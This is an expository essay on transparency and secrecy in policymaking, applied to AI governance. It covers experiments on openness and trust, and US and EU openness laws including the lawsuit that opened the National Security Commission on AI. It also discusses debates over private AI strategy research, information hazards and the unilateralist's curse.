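People in the health care experiment did not know whether anything had been hidden from them. In *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, Juhl and Hilpert (2019) tested what happens when people do know. In July 2017 the researchers asked 2,575 members of a representative German panel to rate an invented agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement that would probably help the German economy but might increase air pollution, and the other half about an environmental agreement.

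Within each half, a third of the participants read nothing about the negotiations. Another third read that the public had full access to every step and that all proposals went online immediately. The rest read that the public had no access and that the results went online only after the talks ended. The agreement was the same in all three cases. The table gives the estimated percentage of people who rated it positively.

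| What people read about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Open at every step | 56 | 76 |
| Nothing | 44 | 76 |
| Secret until the end | 36 | 57 |

Support for both agreements was about 20 percentage points higher when people read that the talks were open than when they read that the talks were secret, which is a large effect for a couple of sentences of text. For the environmental agreement, though, most of the gap arose because secrecy reduced support, since people who read nothing about the talks liked the agreement as much as people who read that they were open. Juhl and Hilpert suggest that openness could add little support because the agreement was already popular.

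By these figures, admitting to closed talks would lose a ministry 9 to 20 points of approval, which gives officials an incentive to hide them. Second-order publicity requires the admission, so a ministry that follows it may look worse than one that conceals its closed talks. But Juhl and Hilpert didn't give people any reason for the secrecy. The penalty might be smaller if the ministry published a sensible rule for when it holds talks in private and promised to publish its reasons afterwards.

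### Trust in regulators

The German participants rated an agreement, so their ratings partly reflect whether they thought it was a good deal. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) instead asked 1,546 Dutch adults how much they trusted the body making the decision. Each person read about a regulator of financial markets, schools or health care. A control group read only a general description of the regulator. The others read a story in which it gave an offender a second chance and later imposed a heavy penalty. Some of them read only the decision, while others also read about the process, the reasons or both.

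People who read the story trusted the regulator slightly more than the control group did. The different versions accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in trust, and the effect was not statistically significant for the financial regulator. Overall, the version people read made little difference, and the decision alone raised trust about as much as the decision with reasons. Reasons alone did better than the other versions only for the schools inspectorate.

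This seems to conflict with the Swedish study, in which students rated a decision lower when it came without reasons. The difference may be because the students were reading about their own phones and teachers, while few of the Dutch participants had a stake in a bank's penalty. The exception, the schools inspectorate, also fits this explanation. Participants thought it had the hardest decision and agreed with its penalty less, perhaps because a fine would leave the school with less money for its pupils. People may want reasons mostly when they doubt the decision.

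The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret because that group never learned that the regulator had done anything, and participants in general preferred the penalty to the second chance. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from approval of a firm regulator rather than from openness.

Of the three, the financial regulator probably most resembles a body that writes rules for AI companies, because its work is technical and remote from most people's lives. Only 28 per cent of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what it does, compared with 59 per cent for the schools inspectorate. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that information may do less to bring such a regulator closer to the public. If so, publishing more about how officials write AI rules might not win much trust from people who have never heard of those officials.

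Wider reviews also find modest effects. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello et al., 2017) reviewed 187 studies and concluded that openness was better at reducing corruption and increasing participation than at producing trust or legitimacy. A later meta-analysis, *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), pooled 436 effect sizes from 49 studies and found a small positive average effect on trust in government (0.13). Some experiments find the opposite effect, so the average leaves out important variation. *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government* (Ripamonti, 2024) found that the results depend on the research design and that observational studies often find a positive link. That link could exist even if openness does not create trust, because a competent and honest government has less to hide and also gives people more reason to trust it.

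### From a page of text to a real secret

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented stories that people read and respond to at once. Juhl and Hilpert cite a study that compared such experiments with real behaviour and found that they generally predicted it well, except when the sample was an unrepresentative group of students. This is less of a problem for the school conference, where the rules would affect students, but it is a reason not to assume that other adults would react as the students did.

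The experiments also measured different things. The students rated a procedure, the Dutch participants rated a regulator, and the German participants rated an agreement. Someone can think a trade agreement is bad and still accept that the government had the right to sign it, so a 20-point fall in approval doesn't necessarily mean that legitimacy fell as much.

The negotiations for a trade agreement between the European Union and the United States set off large protests in 2015 and 2016. Protesters objected partly because even elected representatives could read many of the documents only in a secure room in Brussels. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected an anti-counterfeiting agreement that governments had been negotiating since 2006. Secrecy was one of its main reasons, but members also feared for individual freedoms, so we can't tell how much opposition secrecy alone would have caused.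 An experiment can separate the effect of secrecy from that of an agreement's content, but its participants don't spend months hearing from angry campaigners, as people do in real controversies that last for years.

A more important gap for private advice is that none of these experiments let people accept a decision and then told them much later that it came out of a closed process. Suppose a newspaper finds the researchers' memo a year after governments publish the reporting framework. Readers who had assumed that officials wrote the question about stopping a model's release would learn that it came from five people at a non-profit. De Fine Licht and Naurin argue that disappointment depends on what people expected, so these readers might react more strongly than the Germans who knew about the secrecy from the start. They might also not mind, if the question had worked well for a year. An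 official who keeps such advice quiet can't use the German figures to estimate what she would lose if somebody found out.

### Acceptance and the right to decide

Officials can also win acceptance by looking open. In an experiment with 1,099 participants, reported in *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht found that people who thought a procedure was open also thought it was fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression of its openness came mostly from what outside sources said about it, and actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance. When television cameras arrived at meetings of European ministers, the ministers began having much longer private lunches beforehand, and the commissioner Margot Wallström joked that "we are gaining weight". Viewers who were pleased to see the cameras would have been accepting a process that had moved to these lunches, where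 they couldn't see it.

People's acceptance of a decision doesn't prove that anyone had the right to make it. They may believe something false about how officials made it, or, like the control group in the health care experiment, they may not have had to think about it. A fall in trust also doesn't always mean that openness has failed. *Seeing the State* (Bauhr, Grimes and Harring, 2010) found that greater openness was associated with lower trust in institutions in more corrupt countries. If people there were learning the truth about their officials, the lower trust was an improvement. DemocracySpot's *Between too much and too little* similarly argues that distrusting the government was sometimes the healthiest response when political leaders played down the coronavirus pandemic.

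Distrust can be mistaken too. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe a British proposal to put cameras in operating theatres, which worried surgeons because many of them work to loud rock music. A patient's family watching the video might take the music for carelessness, though it may help a surgeon concentrate for eight hours. If the family lost confidence in her, that would be very weak evidence that she shouldn't be operating.

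The same holds for the memo. If support for the framework fell by 20 points after the newspaper story, the minister would have a political problem and a good reason to explain herself. But support might fall just as far whether the researchers had hidden good evidence that licensing could pass or had only sent a busy adviser four useful pages. A critic who thinks the researchers should not have written part of the framework would therefore need to show what the adviser didn't hear and who would have said it.

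## When the law requires meetings and advice to be open

A legislature that wants openness has to specify in advance which discussions must be open, whereas a critic of the researchers' memo can wait to see it before arguing about what the adviser failed to hear. Openness laws therefore rely on criteria that an official can check beforehand, such as who set up a group, whether outsiders sit on it, and how many members are in the room. A group that meets the criteria must meet and advise openly, subject to a list of exceptions. These criteria are only a rough guide to influence, and a good deal of advice about AI reaches governments without triggering any duty of openness.

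### Advisory committees in the United States

American presidents, agencies and Congress set up committees to get expertise from outside the government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that these committees go by many names, including task force, panel and council, but do much the same job. FACA, a 1972 statute, governs many of them.

FACA covers a group if it meets four conditions. It must be a committee or similar group. Congress, the President or an agency must have established it, or the President or an agency must "utilize" it. Its purpose must be to advise the President or federal agencies or officers. At least one member must not be a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

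The courts have read these conditions narrowly. For decades, a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, privately gave the Justice Department ratings of candidates for federal judgeships. The department used the ratings, but in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) the Supreme Court held that it did not "utilize" the committee in FACA's sense. In 2005 a federal appeals court considered Vice President Cheney's energy task force, whose formal members were all officials. Critics said industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The court held that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote or a veto, so a lobbyist could attend every meeting without bringing the group under the statute.

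Once FACA applies, though, every meeting must be open to the public under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022). The committee must also announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, unless the President decides otherwise for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* gives the minimum notice as fifteen days, which an agency can shorten in exceptional circumstances if it publishes its reasons. Members of the public may speak or submit statements under reasonable rules. The committee must keep detailed minutes and let people inspect its working papers and drafts. On the grid for the memo, these rules open the agenda, the membership, the evidence and the discussion.

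An agency head can close all or part of an advisory committee meeting but must give written reasons. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States' guide *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, Congress in 1976 gave these committees the same grounds for closure as agencies covered by the Government in the Sunshine Act. Government regulations also generally let subcommittees meet privately if they report to a parent committee. Members may also draft papers together in private. The public can therefore see a committee discuss a text only after a smaller group has argued over it for months.

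FACA also requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints, which open meetings alone cannot ensure. This requirement is hard to enforce. In 2008, a federal appeals court considered a complaint from public health groups that trade advisory committees had no public health representative. It held that the statute gave judges no usable standard for deciding what balance meant.

### Meetings and memos inside agencies

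The Sunshine Act applies to federal agencies headed by a group, such as the Federal Trade Commission, if the President appoints most of the group with the Senate's consent. It does not cover departments headed by a single secretary. A "meeting" takes place when enough members to act for the agency deliberate in a way that settles its business. The agency must normally give a week's notice and let the public watch, unless the meeting falls under one of ten exemptions for matters such as classified information, trade secrets and lawsuits.

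None of the ten exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act protects candour as such. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed its budget discussions, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1982 that Congress had made no general exception for them, even though members might speak less freely in public.

Congress treated documents differently. Under the Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA, anyone can ask an agency for its records, but the fifth of the law's nine exemptions covers memos within and between agencies that a litigant could not obtain in court. This exemption includes the deliberative process privilege, which lets an agency withhold a document if it was written before the agency made its decision and is deliberative, meaning that it was part of the give-and-take of reaching that decision. A recommendation or a draft usually qualifies, but a table of accident figures usually doesn't.

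Advice that officials rejected can stay secret even after they make a decision, partly so that the next adviser will speak freely. But if an agency expressly adopts a memo as its explanation, it can no longer withhold the memo under the privilege. This rule is close to a legal version of the view that published reasons suffice. Congress narrowed the privilege in 2016. An agency must now reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, and it cannot use the privilege for records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them. An official's draft AI policy from March 2026 could stay closed on this ground until March 2051.

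Members of an American commission must usually hold their discussions in public, but a staff memo making the same arguments can stay private. This gives members a reason to express their disagreements in writing instead of meeting.

### The AI commission's closed year

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its other fourteen members included senior people from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

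The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that campaigns on privacy, wrote to the commission's members in February 2019 asking for public hearings. According to EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), by September the commission had held at least thirteen meetings and received more than 100 briefings, without announcing any meeting beforehand or publishing an agenda or minutes. It acknowledged its first three full meetings in press releases, one of them nine days late, and gave no dates for at least nine working-group meetings. For a further meeting in September, EPIC had to rely on an official's public calendar and a tweet from someone who had briefed the members.

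The complaint is one side's account. But the government's defence was that neither openness law applied to the commission, not that the meetings had been open.

In December 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled first on records, holding in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that the commission was an agency under FOIA. The government relied on earlier cases about bodies that only advise the President. Judge Trevor McFadden replied that those cases concerned units inside the White House, and the commission was not one. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost those words to describe the commission in the statute that created it. The same statute expressly exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, from FOIA.

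The question of open meetings took another six months. The government now argued that the commission could not be an advisory committee because it was an agency. It pointed out that FACA generally opens a committee's papers, whereas FOIA's fifth exemption lets an agency withhold some of them. In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. McFadden noted that federal law defines "agency" in two ways. Earlier rulings suggested that a body with substantial power of its own could not be an advisory committee. The commission was an agency under FOIA, but it could only investigate and recommend, so those rulings did not prevent it from also being an advisory committee.

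The government also argued that the members were permanent part-time employees, which would have exempted the commission from FACA. McFadden found that they were temporary, because the commission was temporary, and that they worked only intermittently, since they all had other jobs. He cited a 1993 case about President Clinton's health care task force, in which the judges noted that an agency could easily avoid FACA if it could put private citizens on the payroll for two days and call them employees.

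McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public, and make its records available. He did not decide how many deliberative papers it could withhold. He remarked that FACA's duty to disclose records is subject to FOIA's exemptions, so the two laws together might favour withholding some of these papers.

EPIC lists the documents the commission released. The first batch, 105 pages in January 2020, included emails about a footnote in the commission's interim report that sharply criticised the European Union's data protection law. The commission had blacked out the correspondents' names, so readers could not tell who had discussed the footnote. In April 2020 the commission released papers from its first full meeting, held more than thirteen months earlier. Other batches contained a draft report, working group papers, and emails from Schmidt and four other members.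 The released documents also included a briefing on how advisory commissions should work, which, according to EPIC (2020), made no recommendations about transparency.

On 20 July 2020 the National Security Commission on AI live-streamed its first public meeting. Its members voted unanimously on recommendations (Broadband Breakfast, *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations*, 2020). Viewers couldn't tell whether the members had simply agreed or had settled their differences in the working groups.

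The commission approved its final report at another open meeting in March 2021. The report called for risk assessments and an independent auditor of federal AI systems, but did not propose the binding limits on AI that EPIC had urged. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the two sides settled the lawsuit that July. EPIC had won access to the process but not the result it wanted, which an openness law can't guarantee. The access also came late, because Congress had originally scheduled the commission to end in October 2020, only four months after the order to open its meetings. If Congress had not extended the commission by a year, most of the work would have been over before the public could watch.

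### Documents in the European Union

The main European openness law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives people a right to documents but not a right to attend meetings. Any EU citizen or resident can ask the European Parliament, the Council (where national ministers meet) or the Commission for a document. The institution must reply within fifteen working days, a deadline it can extend once. It must refuse the request if disclosure would harm public security or international relations, even if the public would benefit from disclosure. If disclosure would harm commercial interests or the protection of legal advice, it must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

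The regulation's exception for decision-making is narrower once a decision has been made. Before the decision, an institution can withhold an internal document if releasing it would "seriously undermine" the decision-making process. Afterwards, it can withhold only opinions for internal use in deliberations, and it must show the same serious harm. In either case, the exception doesn't apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. So, unlike the American privilege before 2016, this exception has never protected a document merely because it records advice given before a decision.

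The courts decided how serious the harm must be. In 2008 the campaign group Access Info Europe asked the Council for a note recording the changes each government wanted to the openness regulation itself. The Council released the proposals but removed the countries' names, arguing that governments would find it harder to change their positions if those positions were public. This was Madison's argument for secrecy at the constitutional convention. The General Court rejected it in 2011, holding that citizens can understand that someone who makes a proposal may later amend it, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in *Council v Access Info Europe* (2013). The judges did not have evidence of the kind gathered at the Federal Reserve. They held that in lawmaking an institution must show a real risk to its decisions, and that the Council's fears were too general.

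*De Capitani v Parliament* (2018) extended this reasoning to trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate most EU laws. Negotiators use tables with four columns, three for the institutions' positions and the fourth for the provisional compromise. When Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked for such tables in 2015, Parliament withheld the fourth column of two tables on a law about the police agency Europol. The General Court ruled that Parliament could not presume that the fourth column was confidential and had not shown that releasing it would do serious harm.

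The fourth column is much more useful than a published result because readers can see a compromise while it can still change. However, it does not show who gave way or why, and the talks themselves remain closed. De Capitani won his case almost two years after the Europol law had passed, so the ruling came too late for anyone who objected to that law, though it helped people who wanted to follow later ones.

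These judgments rest on the idea that citizens should be able to follow how the laws that bind them are made. In 2018 the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the impact assessments that the Commission prepares before proposing a law. The principle is harder to apply to rules that companies accept voluntarily, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### What falls outside

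Neither legal system has a general rule requiring advice to be open. An official who phones one expert has not formed an advisory committee, and in most cases no law requires her to record the call. Like the bar association's committee, a think tank can fall outside the advisory committee law even if it discusses a policy privately for years and sends its conclusions to every agency in Washington. FOIA and Regulation 1049/2001 give access to documents that public bodies hold, so they do not cover a study that a company keeps to itself, even if it shows that a product is dangerous.

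Talks between governments are mostly closed as well. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that sessions in which members of the Federal Communications Commission discussed telecommunications with their European counterparts were not meetings under the Sunshine Act, because the members were exchanging views without conducting the agency's business. In Europe, the exception for international relations cannot be weighed against the public interest. The officials who negotiated the reporting framework would therefore have had little trouble keeping their discussions closed, although their question about stopping a model's release applies to companies in every country that adopts the framework.

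Disclosure can also be harder to obtain when a government buys AI from a company. The public body can refuse a request on security grounds while the supplier claims that the same document contains trade secrets, and the requester must overcome both objections. When someone asked the EU's border agency, Frontex, for its investigation report on the crash of one of its drones, Frontex consulted the contractor, which opposed any disclosure. Frontex refused the request. It also presented a commercial reason for secrecy as a public one, saying that releasing the report could weaken its position in negotiating similar contracts.

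The supplier may even withhold details from the agency that uses its system, and officials would then be unable to explain the system fully. People can also ask only about systems they know of. When researchers in Brussels asked Frontex about the risk-assessment algorithm in a planned travel authorisation scheme, it replied that "filtering queries" was a better term and that no AI was involved. Such descriptions make it harder for outsiders to frame their next request.

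The EU's AI Act does not remove these obstacles. It provides for a public register of high-risk AI systems, but puts those used in policing, migration and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain supervisors can read. The supervisors can check these systems on the public's behalf, but they must keep trade secrets and security information confidential, so the public will find it hard to judge how well they do it.

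### Three AI cases under American law

The table shows how the American rules apply to an advisory board on AI, a private memo like the researchers', and a company's internal committee that decides whether a new model is safe to release.

| | Federal advisory board | Memo to an official | Company safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it meet in public? | Yes, under FACA, if it includes outsiders and no exemption applies | No | No |
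| Must anyone announce it? | Yes, in the Federal Register | No | No |
| Can the public get the documents? | Usually, apart from exempt material | Often, if an agency holds the memo and someone asks | Only those an agency holds, apart from trade secrets and other exempt material |

Whether a federal advisory board must meet in public depends on the statute used to create it. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in 2020, is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) and has held public meetings. But when President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security in 2023 to set up a board on AI safety and security, he told it to use a law that lets the department's secretary exempt committees from FACA. The public may therefore be able to watch only one of two boards that have similar members and consider similar questions.

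If the five researchers had sent their memo to an adviser at the Commerce Department, FACA would not apply, because nobody in government set up or controlled their group. But the memo would be in the agency's files, and the public might well be able to obtain it. The department might claim the deliberative process privilege, which covers some outside consultants as if they were staff. In 2001, however, the Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege to Native American tribes that had written to an agency about water rights, because they were pressing their own interests. Unsolicited advice from a campaigning non-profit looks more like the tribes' letters than like a consultant's report.

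But FOIA does little to expose a deep secret, because somebody has to know enough to ask for the memo. The researchers could also have avoided the law by writing to a member of the President's immediate staff, whom FOIA does not cover.

None of these duties apply to the company's committee, even if its decision affects more people than anything the advisory board recommends. If the committee reports to an agency, FOIA protects commercial information that the company normally keeps private, at least where the agency has promised confidentiality. Dewey would have called the committee's discussion public business because of its consequences. Under American law, openness depends on who set up the committee and who holds its papers, and by both tests the discussion is private.

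### Where the discussion goes

Even where the law applies, people can move discussion out of open meetings. The Administrative Conference, which studies how federal agencies work, reviewed the Sunshine Act in 1984 and concluded that it had made discussion among commissioners less collegial. They talked one to one, sent messages through their staff, and decided more matters by notation voting, in which members vote on a circulated paper without meeting. When the Conference revisited the subject in 2014, notation voting was still common.

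When the law defines a meeting as a gathering of enough members to act, commissioners can easily deliberate in private. On a five-member commission, three members are enough to act, so any two can talk privately. The chair can visit the other four one at a time, learn everyone's position and arrange a majority before the public meeting starts. But she can't bring all five together in private to hear the same objection and answer it. On a three-member commission, two are enough to act, so two colleagues who discuss a case in private may be breaking the law.

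FACA was intended to open up deliberation, but it similarly gives officials a reason to discourage it. The law covers groups that give collective advice, so officials can avoid it by inviting a dozen experts to a round table and asking each for an individual opinion. They then hear each expert's view but don't learn what the experts would have concluded after arguing with one another.

Defenders of open meetings reply that much of the evidence against these laws comes from people whom the law constrains, and who have reasons to dislike it. They add that commissioners already lobbied one another in corridors before 1976, though no one has good figures on how much. Notation voting at least attaches each vote to a name, which a relaxed private discussion might not. Even when a meeting is rehearsed, the agency must announce its agenda in advance, which gives a small charity a chance to object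 before the vote.

A legislature can also close gaps in the law that let officials hold discussions outside open meetings. Florida's open-meetings law covers any two members of the same board who discuss business likely to come before it, which rules out the chair's round of visits. It also stops two members from privately testing a half-formed idea on each other. In 1995 a committee of the Administrative Conference suggested loosening the rules instead, through a trial in which commissioners could talk privately if they published a summary soon afterwards. That might have restored real discussion among commissioners, but the public would have had to rely on the commissioners' own account of it.

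## AI strategy research conducted in private

American and European openness laws give nobody a right to listen while the five researchers talk only among themselves, so the researchers decide what to make public. In 2019, real researchers argued about that choice on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk post their ideas. David Kristoffersson and two colleagues had published an article there calling for more strategy research on existential risks, the dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They encouraged researchers to post even rough strategic ideas, unless spreading them would be dangerous.

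### An argument about private documents

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, commented that someone had told him people were discussing a "fair bit" of AI strategy research privately in Google documents. They worked at places such as OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. From the article's acknowledgements, he guessed that its authors had little contact with those discussions, and he had none himself. People in that position could try to join the private discussions, press for a public forum and invite strategy researchers to it, or start a parallel public discussion.

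He thought the parallel discussion was probably best, as long as it could find enough people and money and the ideas were not too dangerous. He based this on the risk of error rather than on anyone's right to watch. Each way of organising research has its own biases, so a field that uses several should have fewer blind spots. He pointed out that Bitcoin came out of informal online discussion rather than a university, company or government laboratory. One of the article's authors agreed, and added that outsiders could learn from a public discussion and later contribute to it.

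Another commenter thought that public strategy research would probably do more harm than good, because good strategy would pose information hazards (risks of harm from spreading true information) and bad strategy would confuse people.

A reply called this a very strong claim and offered two counterexamples, both public and seemingly useful. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI may arrive as a collection of specialised services rather than as a single agent. "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016) examines what goes wrong when any member of a group can act alone. The commenter answered that neither was public in the relevant sense, that a "nonpublic process" can produce good public outcomes, and that no public discussion had led to Drexler's report.

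By this point the commenter was defending closed proceedings whose results are published, a much milder position than the opening claim. Drexler's report is fair evidence that closed research can go well. It doesn't show that an open discussion of the same ideas would have gone badly, since nobody held one, and Bitcoin is about equally good evidence for openness. We can't tell from either example how often open or closed research fails.

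Kristoffersson suggested a compromise of semi-independent teams, separate enough to explore different questions but with enough contact to learn from one another. He also thought ten active people would be enough for a lively public discussion. He reasoned that if people could discuss Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in public, they could also discuss the harmless parts of strategy.

It is unclear how much the privacy had to do with danger. Wei Dai had posted strategic ideas on a public forum and heard little from people who worked on strategy professionally. He didn't know whether they weren't reading the forum or weren't comfortable discussing strategy there. Kristoffersson guessed it was a bit of both, and attributed much of it to incentives and habit. Someone at FHI or OpenAI could get quick comments from colleagues and had no particular reason to post on a forum. Writing things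 up is also slow. The former head of another research organisation recalled that offering colleagues more money would not have made them publish their strategic ideas any faster, and that paying others to interview them had mostly failed.

Those colleagues may have been missing the benefits of commenting on other people's posts, which the essay *Forum participation as a research strategy* recommends as a way of doing research. Someone who reads a post intending to comment soon notices what they don't know, and an answer to one person's argument often applies more widely. The writer says their best ideas came from forums, but also that they find it unusually easy to comment, so the method may suit other people less well.

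If a document is private only because nobody got round to posting it, its authors can't justify the secrecy by saying that publication would be dangerous. They may not need much justification while the document influences nobody, but once it starts to shape policy, they need a better reason than lack of time.

A second exchange in 2019 followed an essay alleging that people had reasons to exaggerate how soon advanced AI would arrive. One commenter was willing to believe that enthusiasm for technology explained why 73 per cent of technology executives expected a "singularity" within ten years. But the commenter thought it quite unreasonable to suggest that people should openly discuss strategic considerations about dual-use technology, which can do both good and harm.

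Both points can be right, which makes private claims hard for outsiders to judge. Suppose a researcher says that powerful AI is five years away and that her reasons are too dangerous to publish. She may be telling the truth, but someone exaggerating to attract money would say the same thing. A donor who can't see her reasons has to rely on her track record, or on the judgment of someone who has seen them and has less to gain.

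### What the documents took for granted

Wei Dai later saw some of the private documents, a small sample that he thought was at least somewhat representative. It worried him that they all seemed to rest on the assumption that a reasonable investment in technical safety would produce AI that was both safe and competitive with AI from less careful developers. On that assumption, the main coordination problem is preventing a race in which some developers skimp on safety to get ahead.

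Meanwhile, technical safety researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough. If so, the world would at some point have to agree to stop, limit or slow the development or use of AI, which is a different policy and much harder to negotiate. A proposal to reward companies for investing in safety, which looks sensible if money can solve the problem, would then look like a distraction.

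He asked whether his impression was correct. Someone else who knew people in AI governance agreed, at least about those with little involvement in technical work, but made an exception for Bostrom. Another commenter suggested convincing the technical researchers at the leading organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible, and then asking them to tell their colleagues in governance.

He doubted that it would be so simple. He knew at least one person who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they had come to think the task was too hard. Another had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would ever contribute to safe, competitive AI but, as far as he knew, had never written anything like this publicly. Even if a few such people spoke up, he thought governance researchers would probably dismiss them as outliers. He therefore proposed a private forum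 where people could discuss these concerns more frankly, and a culture in which doing so was normal.

The person who had found a fault in closed research proposed another closed discussion. The proposal makes some sense, because a safety researcher who publicly doubts that the problem can be solved may upset an employer or a funder, and may find it hard to take the doubt back, which was Madison's worry about public commitments. He described the fault as two groups of specialists not hearing each other. A private forum could fix that if both groups joined it, but it wouldn't help people whom neither group knew.

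Another participant, who defended some of the governance researchers' choices, thought extreme international cooperation was about 5 per cent likely and wanted more people to work on it. The participant was still happy for a good share of governance researchers to work on likelier, less extreme measures that would build their credibility. Some researchers may therefore have made the assumption deliberately, as a way to divide the labour. But a deliberate assumption is easy to state at the top of a paper, so that readers who reject it can see which conclusions no longer follow.

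The finding's obvious weakness is that it rests on one person's reading of a few documents the public can't see. Other readers might have noticed qualifications that he missed. The secrecy that may have protected the assumption also makes it hard to check whether he described it fairly.

### Ideas that are dangerous to share

Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that sorted such hazards into types. Data such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus can be dangerous. So can a general idea without any details, if someone learns from it that a certain kind of weapon is possible. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be dangerous, because most people with bad intentions don't know which published facts would help them.

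Computer scientists had also begun to argue about whether to keep some research private. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) described experts who questioned the field's habit of publishing papers even when the findings might harm society. Withholding some of these papers would make computer science more like nuclear and military research, but it would go against decades of practice and could slow the field down.

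Strategy research rarely contains anything as plainly dangerous as a virus's genetic sequence. Some people have therefore proposed discussing strategy in public and keeping only the technical details private. They argue that open discussion of general risks helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need a full list of the risks to set priorities, while an attacker needs the instructions for just one.

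This division is useful but imperfect. Sometimes the general idea is the hard part, and anyone who has it can work out the rest. A strategy can also reveal the facts behind it. One commenter gave the example of the American Space Shuttle, which was officially justified by the implausible claim that it would save money. By this account, Soviet planners inferred that the Americans must have a secret use for the Shuttle, and built their own to be ready when they learned what it was. There was no secret use, but if there had been, they might have discovered it just by asking themselves what the Americans knew that they didn't.

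A biosecurity researcher made a different case for restraint. He or she argued that the people who can act on a given biological risk are usually few and easy to identify, so telling them achieves most of what publication would, with much less danger. Similarly, someone who finds a security flaw in a program normally tells its maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it.

Privately telling a few chosen experts suits a software flaw because it is clear who can repair it. It suits strategy less well. On whether governments should license AI developers, for example, the relevant experts include political scientists and lawyers whom the researchers have never met, and the people affected include nearly everyone. Consulting a few experts may help to correct errors, but it gives no say to the other people who would have to live with the result.

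Secrecy also causes problems within a field. People in biosecurity have complained that newcomers can't easily learn what is safe to discuss, because specialists disagree and a senior colleague who explains why an idea is dangerous also spreads it. The few people who set the limits also have little time to explain their reasoning. As a result, newcomers can't copy or criticise their judgement.

Researchers may also be tempted to call information hazardous when disclosing it would threaten only their plans. If a company had learned in January which rule the five researchers meant to press for, it could have prepared its objections. That would have inconvenienced the researchers, and it might even count as a harm under Bostrom's broad definition. But a company is entitled to argue against a rule it dislikes, and so is a campaigner who prefers licensing. Under Luban's version of the publicity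 test, such opposition does not justify hiding the plan.

### The unilateralist's curse

Ten research groups might each discover the same way to make a widely used AI model help with a cyberattack. If nine keep it secret but the tenth publishes it, wrongly thinking that publication will do no harm, the method becomes public even though the other nine were right to withhold it.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example has to be reckless or selfish. Each group makes its best estimate of the effects, estimates vary, and the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that publication is safe, and *n* groups judge independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

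1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that groups in this position give some weight to what the others think. The groups could agree to follow the majority, for instance, or a group that can't consult the others could ask why nobody else has published.

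This is a good reason not to publish on impulse, but not a general argument for secrecy. Suppose the ten groups formed a committee in which any member could block a paper, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous. By the same formula, the committee would block a harmless paper 65 per cent of the time. The curse is a reason not to let one person decide alone whether to publish or to withhold.

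Closed networks can also make the unilateralist's curse worse. A researcher outside the network who finds something alarming doesn't know that nine other groups found it last year and decided to say nothing. She takes their silence for ignorance. She might have deferred to them if they had announced that they were withholding something in that area and said whom to ask about it, though such an announcement could attract people who would misuse the finding.

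### How many people should read a draft?

The formula also describes the benefit of openness. Suppose a draft contains a serious error and each reader has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. With five readers, the chance that somebody catches it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With fifty, it is 99.5 per cent. A group that shows its draft only to its own staff is therefore much more likely to miss the error.

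But each reader may also leak the draft. Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety, estimates this risk in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. If each of thirty people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74 per cent chance that all thirty will. That falls to 21 per cent if each person's chance is 95 per cent, and to 4 per cent if it is 90 per cent. The policy concludes that secrets shared with everyone in the company will get out.

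| Readers | Someone catches the error (10% each) | Someone leaks (1% each) | Someone leaks (10% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 99.5% |

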